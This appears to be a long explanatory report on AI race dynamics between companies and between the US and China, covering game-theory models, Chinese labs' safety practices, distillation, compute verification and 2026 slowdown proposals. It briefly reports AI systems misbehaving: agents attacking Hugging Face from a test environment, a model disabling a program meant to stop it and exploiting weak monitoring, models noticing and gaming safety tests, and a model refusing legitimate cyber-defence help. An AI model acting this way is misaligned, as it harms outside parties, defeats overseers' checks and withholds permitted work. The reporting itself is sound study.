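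In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that is well ahead and fears a disaster may prefer to pause, since it will probably win anyway. The state behind may see the pause as its only chance and race to overtake, which the model calls "subversion". This complicates Bessent's view that the United States can agree on safety with China because it is ahead, since a lead may make the United States more willing to slow down but China less willing. If the fear of disaster is great enough, though, both states pause whatever the other does.

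They also find more room for a pause when coming second is less terrible and when neither side is sure that superintelligence is possible. That room depends on how dangerous the leaders of both countries believe superintelligence to be. They cite open letters by prominent researchers and a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is proven safe as evidence that these beliefs are changing. American opinion is weak evidence of what Xi Jinping thinks, and two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a ban. The paper concedes that the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited".

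Rendall and colleagues believe China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, Tan's starting assumption is false for now, but the United States could make it true by racing hard enough to frighten China into joining.

Tan proposes two remedies. The first would make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for twice *D*, the full loss to both sides. The second would make the winner share enough of the prize that coming second is tolerable. The American government could impose either on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, although nobody could collect the damages after the worst kind of disaster. The United States and China would have to agree between themselves how to share the prize, because no court can impose either remedy on them.

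## Do Chinese AI companies face the same pressure?

Tan's model and the one by Roussel and colleagues both treat China as a single player, but Chinese AI companies also compete with one another. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers with powerful open-weight models. It is hard to tell from outside how much these companies distrust each other, though their commercial competition is much easier to see.

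### Price cuts, scarce chips and share listings

Chinese labs cut prices for software developers by up to 99 per cent in the six months to November 2026, according to *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026). In *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026), analysts say companies were offering discounts to win market share as their models became more alike. At least one lab instead charges a premium for its best work. By November, according to TMTPost's *价格战在中国大模型行业结束了，但成本战才刚开始*, the price war had ended and companies were competing to reduce their customers' bills through better engineering.

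A price war leaves a company with less money for safety work but does not give it a reason to release a model early, so it probably threatens testing less than a race to be first does.

Foreign customers could in principle push Chinese labs to be more careful. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, about July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) write that chatbots earn little in China, so the labs increasingly depend on sales abroad. But a joint report published in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American users choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. None of those reasons gives developers an incentive to be careful.

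Nearly every AI researcher whom Graylin and colleagues met in China complained of too little advanced computing power, they wrote in Lawfare in July. Engineers told them that Huawei's chips are about two generations behind the best foreign ones, so Chinese labs still train their leading models largely on Nvidia hardware accessed through partners abroad. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had run out of capacity. In August DeepSeek began charging twice as much during working hours as at other times, according to Xinhua's *오픈AI발 가격 경쟁에 중국 LLM도 가세...상용화 역량이 성패 가른다* (2026).

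Several people at the conference argued that American chip controls make Chinese AI less safe, because a lab that is short of computing power will test its models less thoroughly. They have an interest in saying this, since they want more chips. The argument has some force for the smaller labs, because the $25 million that Scott Alexander allowed for dangerous-capability tests is a small expense for Alibaba but might not be for Moonshot. But a chip shortage can't explain why companies publish so few results, because publishing them takes almost no computing power. A shortage also slows down the next model, which gives everybody more time.

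Several Chinese developers have listed their shares in Shanghai or Hong Kong or are preparing to. Shanghai's STAR Market accepts companies that have never made a profit. Investors may press a listed company to grow faster, but nobody has shown that a listing led a Chinese developer to test less.

DeepSeek faces less of this pressure. The state now owns part of it, and Graylin and colleagues say it has no conventional business model and its valuation rests partly on the expectation of state support. If commercial pressure were the main reason for weak safety work, DeepSeek should be one of the more careful Chinese companies. But it scored lower than Alibaba and Z.ai in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). This is only one company, and the grades depend heavily on what companies disclose.

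### Giving the model away

Many Chinese companies let anyone download their best models. Lab leaders told Graylin and colleagues that they do this for commercial reasons and that the government had not pressed them to stop. Open release wins users and lets other organisations run a model when its developer lacks the chips to serve everyone. Moonshot still tried to protect its income with a licence for K3 that limits how large cloud companies can sell access to the model.

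Releasing models for download probably reduces safety more than any other competitive habit of Chinese companies. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can block a dangerous customer or repair a weak safeguard. Once people have downloaded the model, the company can do neither, so it has to get the safeguards right before release.

When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no defenders, so a real one would be harder to break into.

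Moonshot was more careful with the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. It removed hacking material from the training data, and AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the changes, though it still did better than its predecessor. Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If American models get better at hacking, Moonshot can release a more dangerous model and still meet that aim. Google's allowance for similar public models has the same weakness.

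Open models can also help defenders. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an American model refused requests for help with cyber defence, and the defenders used Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 instead.

### What is known about their safety work

China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, describes a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The researchers could match published safety results to only 31 of the models, and only nine had a result by the day of launch. They found no safety disclosure for 813.

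These figures measure what companies publish, so they are weak evidence of how much the companies test. DeepSeek, for example, reportedly tests its models for extreme risks but doesn't publish the results. The companies also released an average of about 95 models each, most of which can't have been flagships. The figures might look better if they covered only flagships.

The Future of Life Institute's panel of seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 2026. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-minus and DeepSeek an F. None of the three had published a safety framework, and the panel thought their grades mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than their own initiative. But xAI and France's Mistral also failed, and the best company, Anthropic, got only a C-plus. Being based in China is therefore a poor predictor of a failing grade, although no Chinese company came close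 to the three American leaders.

Chinese companies have signed several voluntary safety commitments. Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu, was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the 2024 Seoul commitments. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, reports that 17 companies endorsed a set of domestic commitments. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) found that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, though compliance was patchy everywhere, and that DeepSeek was not among the signatories of the second round of domestic commitments. The main Chinese developer to have published both a risk framework and its own test results is Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is state-backed and has less need to compete for customers.

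Outside tests fill some of the gaps. In July 2025 CAICT, a government-linked research institute, published ratings of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated nine as medium risk, three as low risk and one as "controllable", according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT has found serious risks in other tests too, but it usually doesn't name the models, so customers can't use the results to choose a safer one.

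In October 2026 a Chinese safety group found that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but could still switch off a program designed to stop it, exploit weak monitoring and, on long tasks, obey deceptive instructions (AsiaOne, *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, 2026). Some of the improvement may not be real, because models may behave better when they notice a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone within months from almost never noticing a test to noticing nearly as often as American ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that one scenario was probably fictional.

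There are other signs of growing interest. Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Most of the research groups are at universities, so the increase is weak evidence about companies. In the autumn, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported a new safety department at ByteDance and a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

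### What the state asks for

Chinese companies have to satisfy a regulator that their American rivals don't have. The Cyberspace Administration of China registers their algorithms, assesses the security of their models and enforces rules on content. Concordia AI reported that since April 2026, companies have also been required to have ethics committees that review AI projects.

These rules are mainly about political control. People close to the regulators told Graylin and colleagues that "safety" in practice means security and control of information, with much less attention to biological or chemical weapons. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, describes a September essay by China's minister of state security that lists six kinds of AI risk, starting with hostile forces using fake video to stir up unrest. Lee argues that Chinese developers usually worry more about breaking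 a content rule than about a future catastrophe, because a violation could put them out of business. Companies must pass these checks to sell their products, so the work they do to pass them does not add to their safety margin.

The rules show that Beijing can burden all its companies at once, though it has sometimes chosen not to. After ChatGPT appeared, officials drafted a rule that all training data must reflect "core socialist values". The rule, which never took effect, would have set Chinese companies back by months, according to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*.

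In 2026 the government considered stronger measures. The commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, with options as strict as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026). In October, draft export controls proposed banning the export of AI technology that generates malware. CNAS saw this as a possible turn away from open models, while Concordia AI did not expect it to end them. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

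None of these measures would limit how fast a company can develop a model for use inside China. China's official safety framework has covered catastrophic risk in more detail since 2025, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes an attempt to improve safety without heavy-handed regulation. Shanghai AI Laboratory may be the country's most skilled tester, yet Triolo found little public evidence that it can demand to see a competitor's model before release.

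### Capability or adoption?

People who think Beijing is racing to build the most capable AI can cite its stake in DeepSeek, which is pursuing AGI, and its help in allocating scarce chip production. Lee notes that Chinese military doctrine offers little support for restraint. The House Homeland Security Committee says China gives models away to make other countries dependent on it, and that state money supports the effort.

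The opposite view is that Beijing mostly wants AI to be widely used. Its "AI+" plan aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, and local officials have their own reasons to show progress. Kristy Loke, one of Graylin's co-authors, thinks Xi's emphasis on openness in effect rejects the idea that a few months' lead is decisive. Chinese labs also tend to define AGI modestly, as AI "smart enough to do human work".

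The second view has better evidence, since the government has published targets for adoption but nothing as specific for AGI. But a state that cares mainly about adoption can still have companies that race for capability, as Alibaba's plan to build superintelligence suggests. Rapid adoption is also risky, because it puts AI agents into offices and factories before anyone has much experience of how they fail. However, a country focused on adoption loses less from a delay of a few months at the frontier.

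### Training on American models' answers

American companies accuse Chinese ones of distilling their models. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to prompt Claude over 16 million times. In June it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of an even larger campaign (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot in September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

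That month the FBI and two other American agencies said Chinese developers had been doing this since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry's reply that such claims were "unfounded accusations or smears". *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry instead said developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

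The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Distillation is a common technique, but the American complaint is about using it on a competitor's model through false accounts and against the terms of use. At least one Chinese company also saw a problem with distilling rivals' models. ByteDance reportedly banned its researchers from doing so in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*).

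Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation has helped. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to it, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures count attempts to copy and don't measure what the copiers gained. Guyot (2026), in *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude*, says distillation saves some costs but does not make up for the shortage of chips. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is so much weaker at hacking than the leading American models. That would make sense if American models refuse most hacking requests, because there would be few answers to copy.

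Copying matters for safety because it shortens a lead that the top American company could have used for testing. If a Chinese company would need eight months to match a new American model on its own, but only five by training on that model's answers, copying shortens the lead by three months.

A Chinese company can't copy a model it can't use, so an American company that tests for an extra month before release also delays the copying by a month. The delay is lost if another American company releases an equally good model in the meantime, because the Chinese company can copy that one instead.

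## When would rivals that distrust each other both slow down?

A company loses less by delaying a model if its rivals delay theirs too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) quotes his answer, "I think so." Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

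In their second paper on the subject, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, look for conditions in which two companies that care only about profit would each choose to slow down.

### Two companies and a safety level

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two companies that each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. The frontier is the capability of the leading company. A safety level, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the safety level. When the frontier is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the danger may grow as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

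In the model, a company's profit grows with its own capability at rate *α* and falls with its rival's at rate *β*. Because *α* is larger than *β*, both companies earn more if they advance together. The model leaves out enmity, since each company cares who is ahead only because it affects its own profit. Distrust matters only by changing what each company expects the other to do.

Suppose the companies are level and exactly at the safety level. If both pace, advancing at speed *g*, their profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*) and they run no risk. If both race, their profits grow at *α* − *β*, but a disaster may end them. Fudenberg and Koh sum up that danger in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth exactly what it is worth with the actual, possibly rising, danger. With a discount rate of *r* and an effective hazard of *λ*, each dollar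 of current profit is worth

1/[*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)] if both pace, and 1/[*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*] if both race.

Pacing is worth more when *λ* exceeds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the extra profit growth the two companies get from racing together.

If a company's rival will race whatever happens, slowing down reduces the company's own growth by (1 − *g*)*α*. It does best by racing unless the hazard is higher than that. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 1/2, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

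| Effective hazard | In the example | Is it stable for both to pace? | Is it stable for both to race? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 0.5 | No | Yes |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 1 | Yes | No |

Fudenberg and Koh set the discount rate in this example at 3 per unit of time. If a company discounts future profits at 30 per cent a year, one unit of time is ten years, and the cutoffs are annual disaster risks of roughly 5 and 10 per cent.

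Below the lower cutoff, both companies prefer racing to slowing down together, as in the deadlock described earlier, so building trust between them would change nothing. In a fast-growing industry, they could prefer racing even when the danger is very high. If racing together added 50 percentage points a year to profit growth, two companies guided only by profit would race until the chance of disaster reached about 40 per cent a year. The model counts only the profits they would lose, and Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that also cared about the public's losses would find it easier to slow down.

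Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs because companies have less growth to gain by outpacing it. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Stronger commercial rivalry can also make pacing easier to sustain. If *β* rises from 1 to 1.5, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25, because each company's progress cancels more of the other's gain and both gain less when they race. The upper cutoff stays at 1, so the companies could still end up racing.

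### Going first

At a hazard of 0.9, the companies are in an assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which the leader is at the safety level and 0.1 ahead of its rival. The leader slows to half speed while the rival keeps racing and catches up.

If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to race too. It has avoided danger for a while but lost its lead, and it earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. If the rival slows down once it has caught up, the same formulas give the leader about 0.37. The leader therefore risks losing 1.5 per cent to gain about 7 per cent, and it should slow down if it sees more than roughly a 17 per cent chance that the rival will do the same. Two companies could meet that condition even if they distrusted each other a good deal.

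The required trust rises quickly as the danger falls. At a constant hazard of 0.6, two companies that are level could still pace together. But a leader that is 0.1 ahead would keep racing even if it were certain that its rival would pace after catching up, because it would lose more by giving up its lead than it would gain in safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a longer lead lets the leader take more care, but here the leader earns money from its lead every day and doesn't want to give it up.

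Fudenberg and Koh find that the company behind races until it catches up, and only then do both companies slow down. This may be the least welcome part of their result for the company that is ahead. They also find that the follower has a reason to hurry, because the leader loses more by waiting when the follower is slow.

A slowdown also becomes harder if companies delay it too long. Once the frontier is far enough above the safety level, both companies would rather race, because waiting for safety to catch up means a long period of lost growth during which a disaster could still happen.

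### The threat of racing again

Rivals can both slow down without trusting each other's intentions if each can punish the other for speeding up. Suppose both pace, and each will race forever if the other speeds up. In the example, pacing is worth 0.4 to each company. A company that speeds up and is caught at once gets only 0.3448, the value of a race, so it has no reason to speed up.

Threats often fail because carrying them out would hurt the company that made them. A threat to race if a rival races is believable when the danger is between the two cutoffs, because racing is then the best reply. Above the upper cutoff the threat is not believable, but it isn't needed, because the danger alone deters the companies from racing.

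But cooperation between the companies may not be safe. Fudenberg and Koh show that when profits grow fast enough, two companies can earn more by taking turns racing ahead while the other waits than they would by pacing. This arrangement is stable, and both companies would prefer it to the safe one, but it exposes everyone to some danger.

### What rivals can't see

A threat to resume racing deters cheating only if the rival notices the cheating in time. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a model and releasing it, and assume that rivals learn of the progress only on release. A company that secretly speeds up can then build a permanent lead before its rivals start racing.

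The longest delay at which pacing still works depends heavily on the level of danger. For a constant hazard of 0.9 in the example, the formula gives about 0.61 units, or six years on the ten-year scale. For a hazard of 0.6, it gives 0.09 units, or between ten and eleven months. AI companies' fortunes change faster than that scale implies. If every rate were five times as high, the limit of ten to eleven months would fall to about two months.

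Real delays are about that long. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses a chart by METR to compare the models available to Anthropic's staff with those available to the public between late February and late September 2026. The internal models were ahead by an average of about 5 points on a capability index. Epoch AI equates 8 points on its own index with about four months of progress, so if the two scales are comparable, the gap was roughly two and a half months. That is longer than the 30 days between the releases of OpenAI's and Anthropic's summer flagships, so either company could be well ahead without the other knowing.

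The delay could get longer. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, a set of interviews published in March 2026, asked whether companies would release models that can do AI research. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models for themselves, and 20 per cent expected a public release. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported those fears, drawing on more than two dozen sources. If a company decides that a model is too dangerous ever to release, rivals that judge its progress by its releases will never learn how far the company has got.

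Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a hidden model earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release. Both assumptions now look wrong. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex programming tool, wrote that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before it became generally available. He added that it had let his team bring some plans forward by six months (Liberty, 2026, *Living One Model Ahead*). If a hidden model speeds up work on the next one, racing in secret is more tempting than the formula implies. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment, so a company that races in secret also exposes itself to danger sooner than the formula implies.

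Releasing models sooner would shorten the delay. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build a better one, and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would require the model to be publicly available during that time. Brinton would let companies do research only with models they have already released. Under either rule, rivals could see roughly what a company was working with. But criminals would also get access to a dangerous model earlier, and Chinese companies would have more time to train on its answers. Telling a trusted outsider about the model instead of releasing it would avoid both problems, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator could be that outsider.

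### When openness helps

Showing rivals internal progress can help both slow down if they can keep responding to what they see. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can keep changing their speed, so a company that sees its rival slow down can slow down too, and one that sees its rival speed up can punish it. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing each other's capabilities can make teams less careful, but teams in their model choose a level of safety only once, so a team that learns its rival is close can only respond by cutting corners. Continuous evidence of how fast each company is moving may therefore be useful even if a one-off announcement of how good its models are would do harm.

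Even continuous evidence can hurt if it arrives at the wrong speed. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study companies that can only stop permanently. Each company learns only after a random delay that the other has stopped, and each suspects that the other may be a fanatic who will never stop. In their numerical example, racing is so dangerous that each company's payoff is 10 if they stop together and about 1.2 if they race forever.

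Because the stakes are so lopsided, rivals need very little trust to both slow down. Suppose each company puts the chance that its rival is sensible at about 8 per cent. If news of a stop takes more than 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, two sensible companies can agree to stop on the same date, because waiting to see whether the other has stopped would take too long and be too dangerous. If news takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, waiting is quick and safe enough to be tempting, so each company waits for the other and both race until disaster. If news travels faster still, a company can risk stopping first, because a sensible rival will soon notice and follow. Below about 5 per cent trust, the companies race however fast news travels.

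These percentages come from an extreme example, but partial monitoring could cause the same problem in other cases. If companies get only a little better at monitoring each other, the result may just be that each has more reason to wait for the others to slow down first. They could reduce this problem by agreeing on a common date to start slowing down.

### Equal companies and a known safety level

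The two companies in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* have the same prospects and face the same danger. In one result, Fudenberg and Koh let profits differ, and pacing lasts only if each company does better by pacing than by racing. The same logic should apply to beliefs, so the least worried company would decide whether there is a slowdown. If one company's leaders estimate the hazard at 0.9 and the other's at 0.4, the second company prefers to race, and the first can't hold it back by threatening to race too.

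In the model, the companies also can't change the speed of safety research. In reality, they do much of this research themselves, and slowing down might free staff and computing power for more of it. But a company might leave the research to its rival if both could use the results.

Safety research also depends on how capable models are. Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of powerful models from the weak ones they had. He thinks they can learn a lot from today's models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, *g* was low in 2023 and is higher now, which makes pacing easier to sustain.

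A harder problem is that nobody knows where the safety level is. Companies in the theoretical model know it and can stop exactly there, but Anthropic often can't tell whether its own AI models have crossed a danger threshold. Two honest companies could disagree about whether the frontier was safe, and each could see the other's continued progress as a breach.

### A third developer abroad

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but they don't study the case where two companies slow down while a third races. The reasoning below is based on their model, with a third developer added.

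Epoch AI found that the best models available for download had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. If a foreign developer that far behind continued at full speed while two American companies slowed to half speed, it would gain half a month on them every month and catch up in eight months. If it started eight months behind, as CAISI estimated for DeepSeek, it would take 16 months to catch up.

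Until the foreign developer catches up, the two American companies set the frontier, so they can prevent the danger by slowing down. The cutoffs depend on how much danger they can remove this way. Once the foreign developer has overtaken them and passed the safety level, that amount is zero, and racing is again the only stable outcome.

A slowdown of eight months could still be worthwhile. At a hazard of 0.9, both American companies do better by pacing for a time and racing later than by racing at once. But a known end date weakens the threat of punishment that keeps them both to the slowdown. Just before the end, a company can secretly start racing early without fear of punishment, since its rival is about to race anyway. The rival will expect this and want to start earlier still, and the same reasoning repeats back to the beginning of the slowdown. An uncertain end date, or very quick detection,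 would make this less likely.

The foreign developer may not be able to keep up full speed by itself. If it depends partly on copying American models, it will slow down when the American companies do. Chip controls could also slow it down. If it could advance no faster than a safe pace, the American companies could hold to that pace indefinitely without losing their place.

Bringing the third developer into the arrangement would remove the time limit. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh sketch how their limit on the race extends to more than two companies, as long as each immediately sees the others stop. But if the companies behaved as they do in the two-company model, American developers would have to wait for the Chinese one to catch up. Amodei wants to pace development without America losing any of its lead, and in this model China has little reason to accept that.

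This suggests treating a domestic slowdown as a way to gain limited time. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also considers starting with a domestic slowdown, although the group's long-term plan puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation.

### What verification would have to show

The threat of renewed racing works only if a company has timely evidence of how much computing power its rival uses, what the rival is training, and which models the rival's own staff use.

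Computing power is the easiest thing to observe. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that frontier AI can't do without it and that large data centres are hard to hide. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how auditors could use logs and bills to calculate how much computing a cloud customer has done. They would multiply each chip's peak speed by the average share of that speed used, the running time and the number of chips. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days, would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Cloud companies would have to compare records, because a customer could split its work among several of them.

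The total doesn't show whether a company was training a new model or serving customers with an old one. Training uses a lot of power for long periods, but so do climate simulations and other heavy computing, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). As of April 2026, the paper found no published figures for how often power-based monitoring raises false alarms. According to its assessment, software that recognises training is usable now if the operator cooperates, but not yet if the operator might cheat.

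Kimpson (2026) has since published early results in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. He recorded 23.4 hours of the current that AI chips draw while idle, training or answering questions, and tried five ways to disguise training. His monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained forbidden training. When he hid training in short bursts among permitted work, the monitor caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

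Three seconds is far shorter than the months it can take to learn of a rival's progress from a release. But one false alarm every 8.8 hours would be too many in a large data centre, because 10,000 separate monitors with that rate would give inspectors more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The monitor also has to learn from a recording what permitted work looks like, and an operator who secretly trains a model during the recording can make it miss later training without any warning.

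Other tools are at a similar stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides trust, which could matter to companies that suspect each other's equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys the technical feasibility of ways to track and inspect chips, but doesn't cover legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to deliberately control the pace of AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP) has recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

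A company's internal use of models is probably the hardest part to verify, and it matters more as AI does more of the research. A company could obey a limit on training and still move faster by giving its researchers a better model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors review training code and that software scan everything a company's models read and write for forbidden research. Companies already scan for misuse, so scanning for forbidden research too would be fairly easy. Proving to outsiders that the scan covers every model and conversation would be much harder.

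The law helps only a little. California's SB 53 requires large developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it doesn't specify what they should make public, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). That paper proposes that developers disclose what their internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards are in place and who oversees them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) warns that some rules cover deployment but exempt research, and that the line between the two is so unclear that a company could keep a working system outside the rules.

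A company also has good reasons not to show a competitor its research plans. An outsider could instead inspect both companies and tell each only whether the other was keeping to the agreed pace. Both companies would have to trust the inspector, which may be easier than trusting each other.

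## What happened when American companies tried to slow down in 2026?

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down deliberately, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

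The signatories argued that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Several of them were senior enough to argue for a delay inside their own companies. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Amodei. Their appeal to the government suggests they thought a delay by one company would hurt that company too much or achieve too little.

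A company can slow down alone even under pressure. OpenAI paused some of its training in August without waiting for anyone else, though the pause was short and followed an accident.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the statement because he thought it would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. In an assurance game, that knowledge would be valuable by itself. He also wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

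### Amodei's three steps

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, and he feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

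Amodei proposed that every frontier company first let embedded evaluators check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance. Amodei thought the steps could overlap, but he called the evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

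By that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with Dario Amodei's call to slow down (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*). Altman wrote that pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks and promised to give evaluators the same kind of access (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Musk posted, "Dario is right." Hassabis had already said in January that he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too.

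This was a remarkable change of tone, since Altman and Amodei had been unwilling to hold hands for a photograph seven months earlier. But a company gives up very little by agreeing that the industry should slow down. Musk promised nothing in his post, and Altman's specific promise, to admit evaluators, would not by itself slow OpenAI down.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days before the essay. Nvidia sells the chips that most companies use to train their models, so it would probably lose sales if they trained fewer.

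On 14 September Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for new legislation or an exemption from antitrust law, which forbids companies from restricting competition. The next day Chris Lehane of OpenAI confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

### Washington's refusal

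President Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's essay. At his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, he said that the warnings were exaggerated and that "negative forces" were predicting things that wouldn't happen, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He also told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* quotes his view that all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT".

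Garekar (2026) explains in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump sees AI mainly as a contest with China. Trump's allies called the companies' fears overblown or self-serving, and Congress was too divided to act. Garekar thought major legislation was unlikely before a serious incident.

Trump's argument about China is strongest against a long halt by the United States alone. Embedded evaluators would barely reduce America's lead, so the argument is weak against them. But his refusal was a serious obstacle to the rest of Amodei's plan, because only the government could negotiate with China or give the companies legal permission to coordinate.

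### Why agreeing to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The most familiar example is price-fixing, but an agreement to produce less can hurt customers in the same way. If the two bakeries that supply a town agree to bake half as much bread, bread becomes scarcer and its price rises, even if the bakers never discussed prices.

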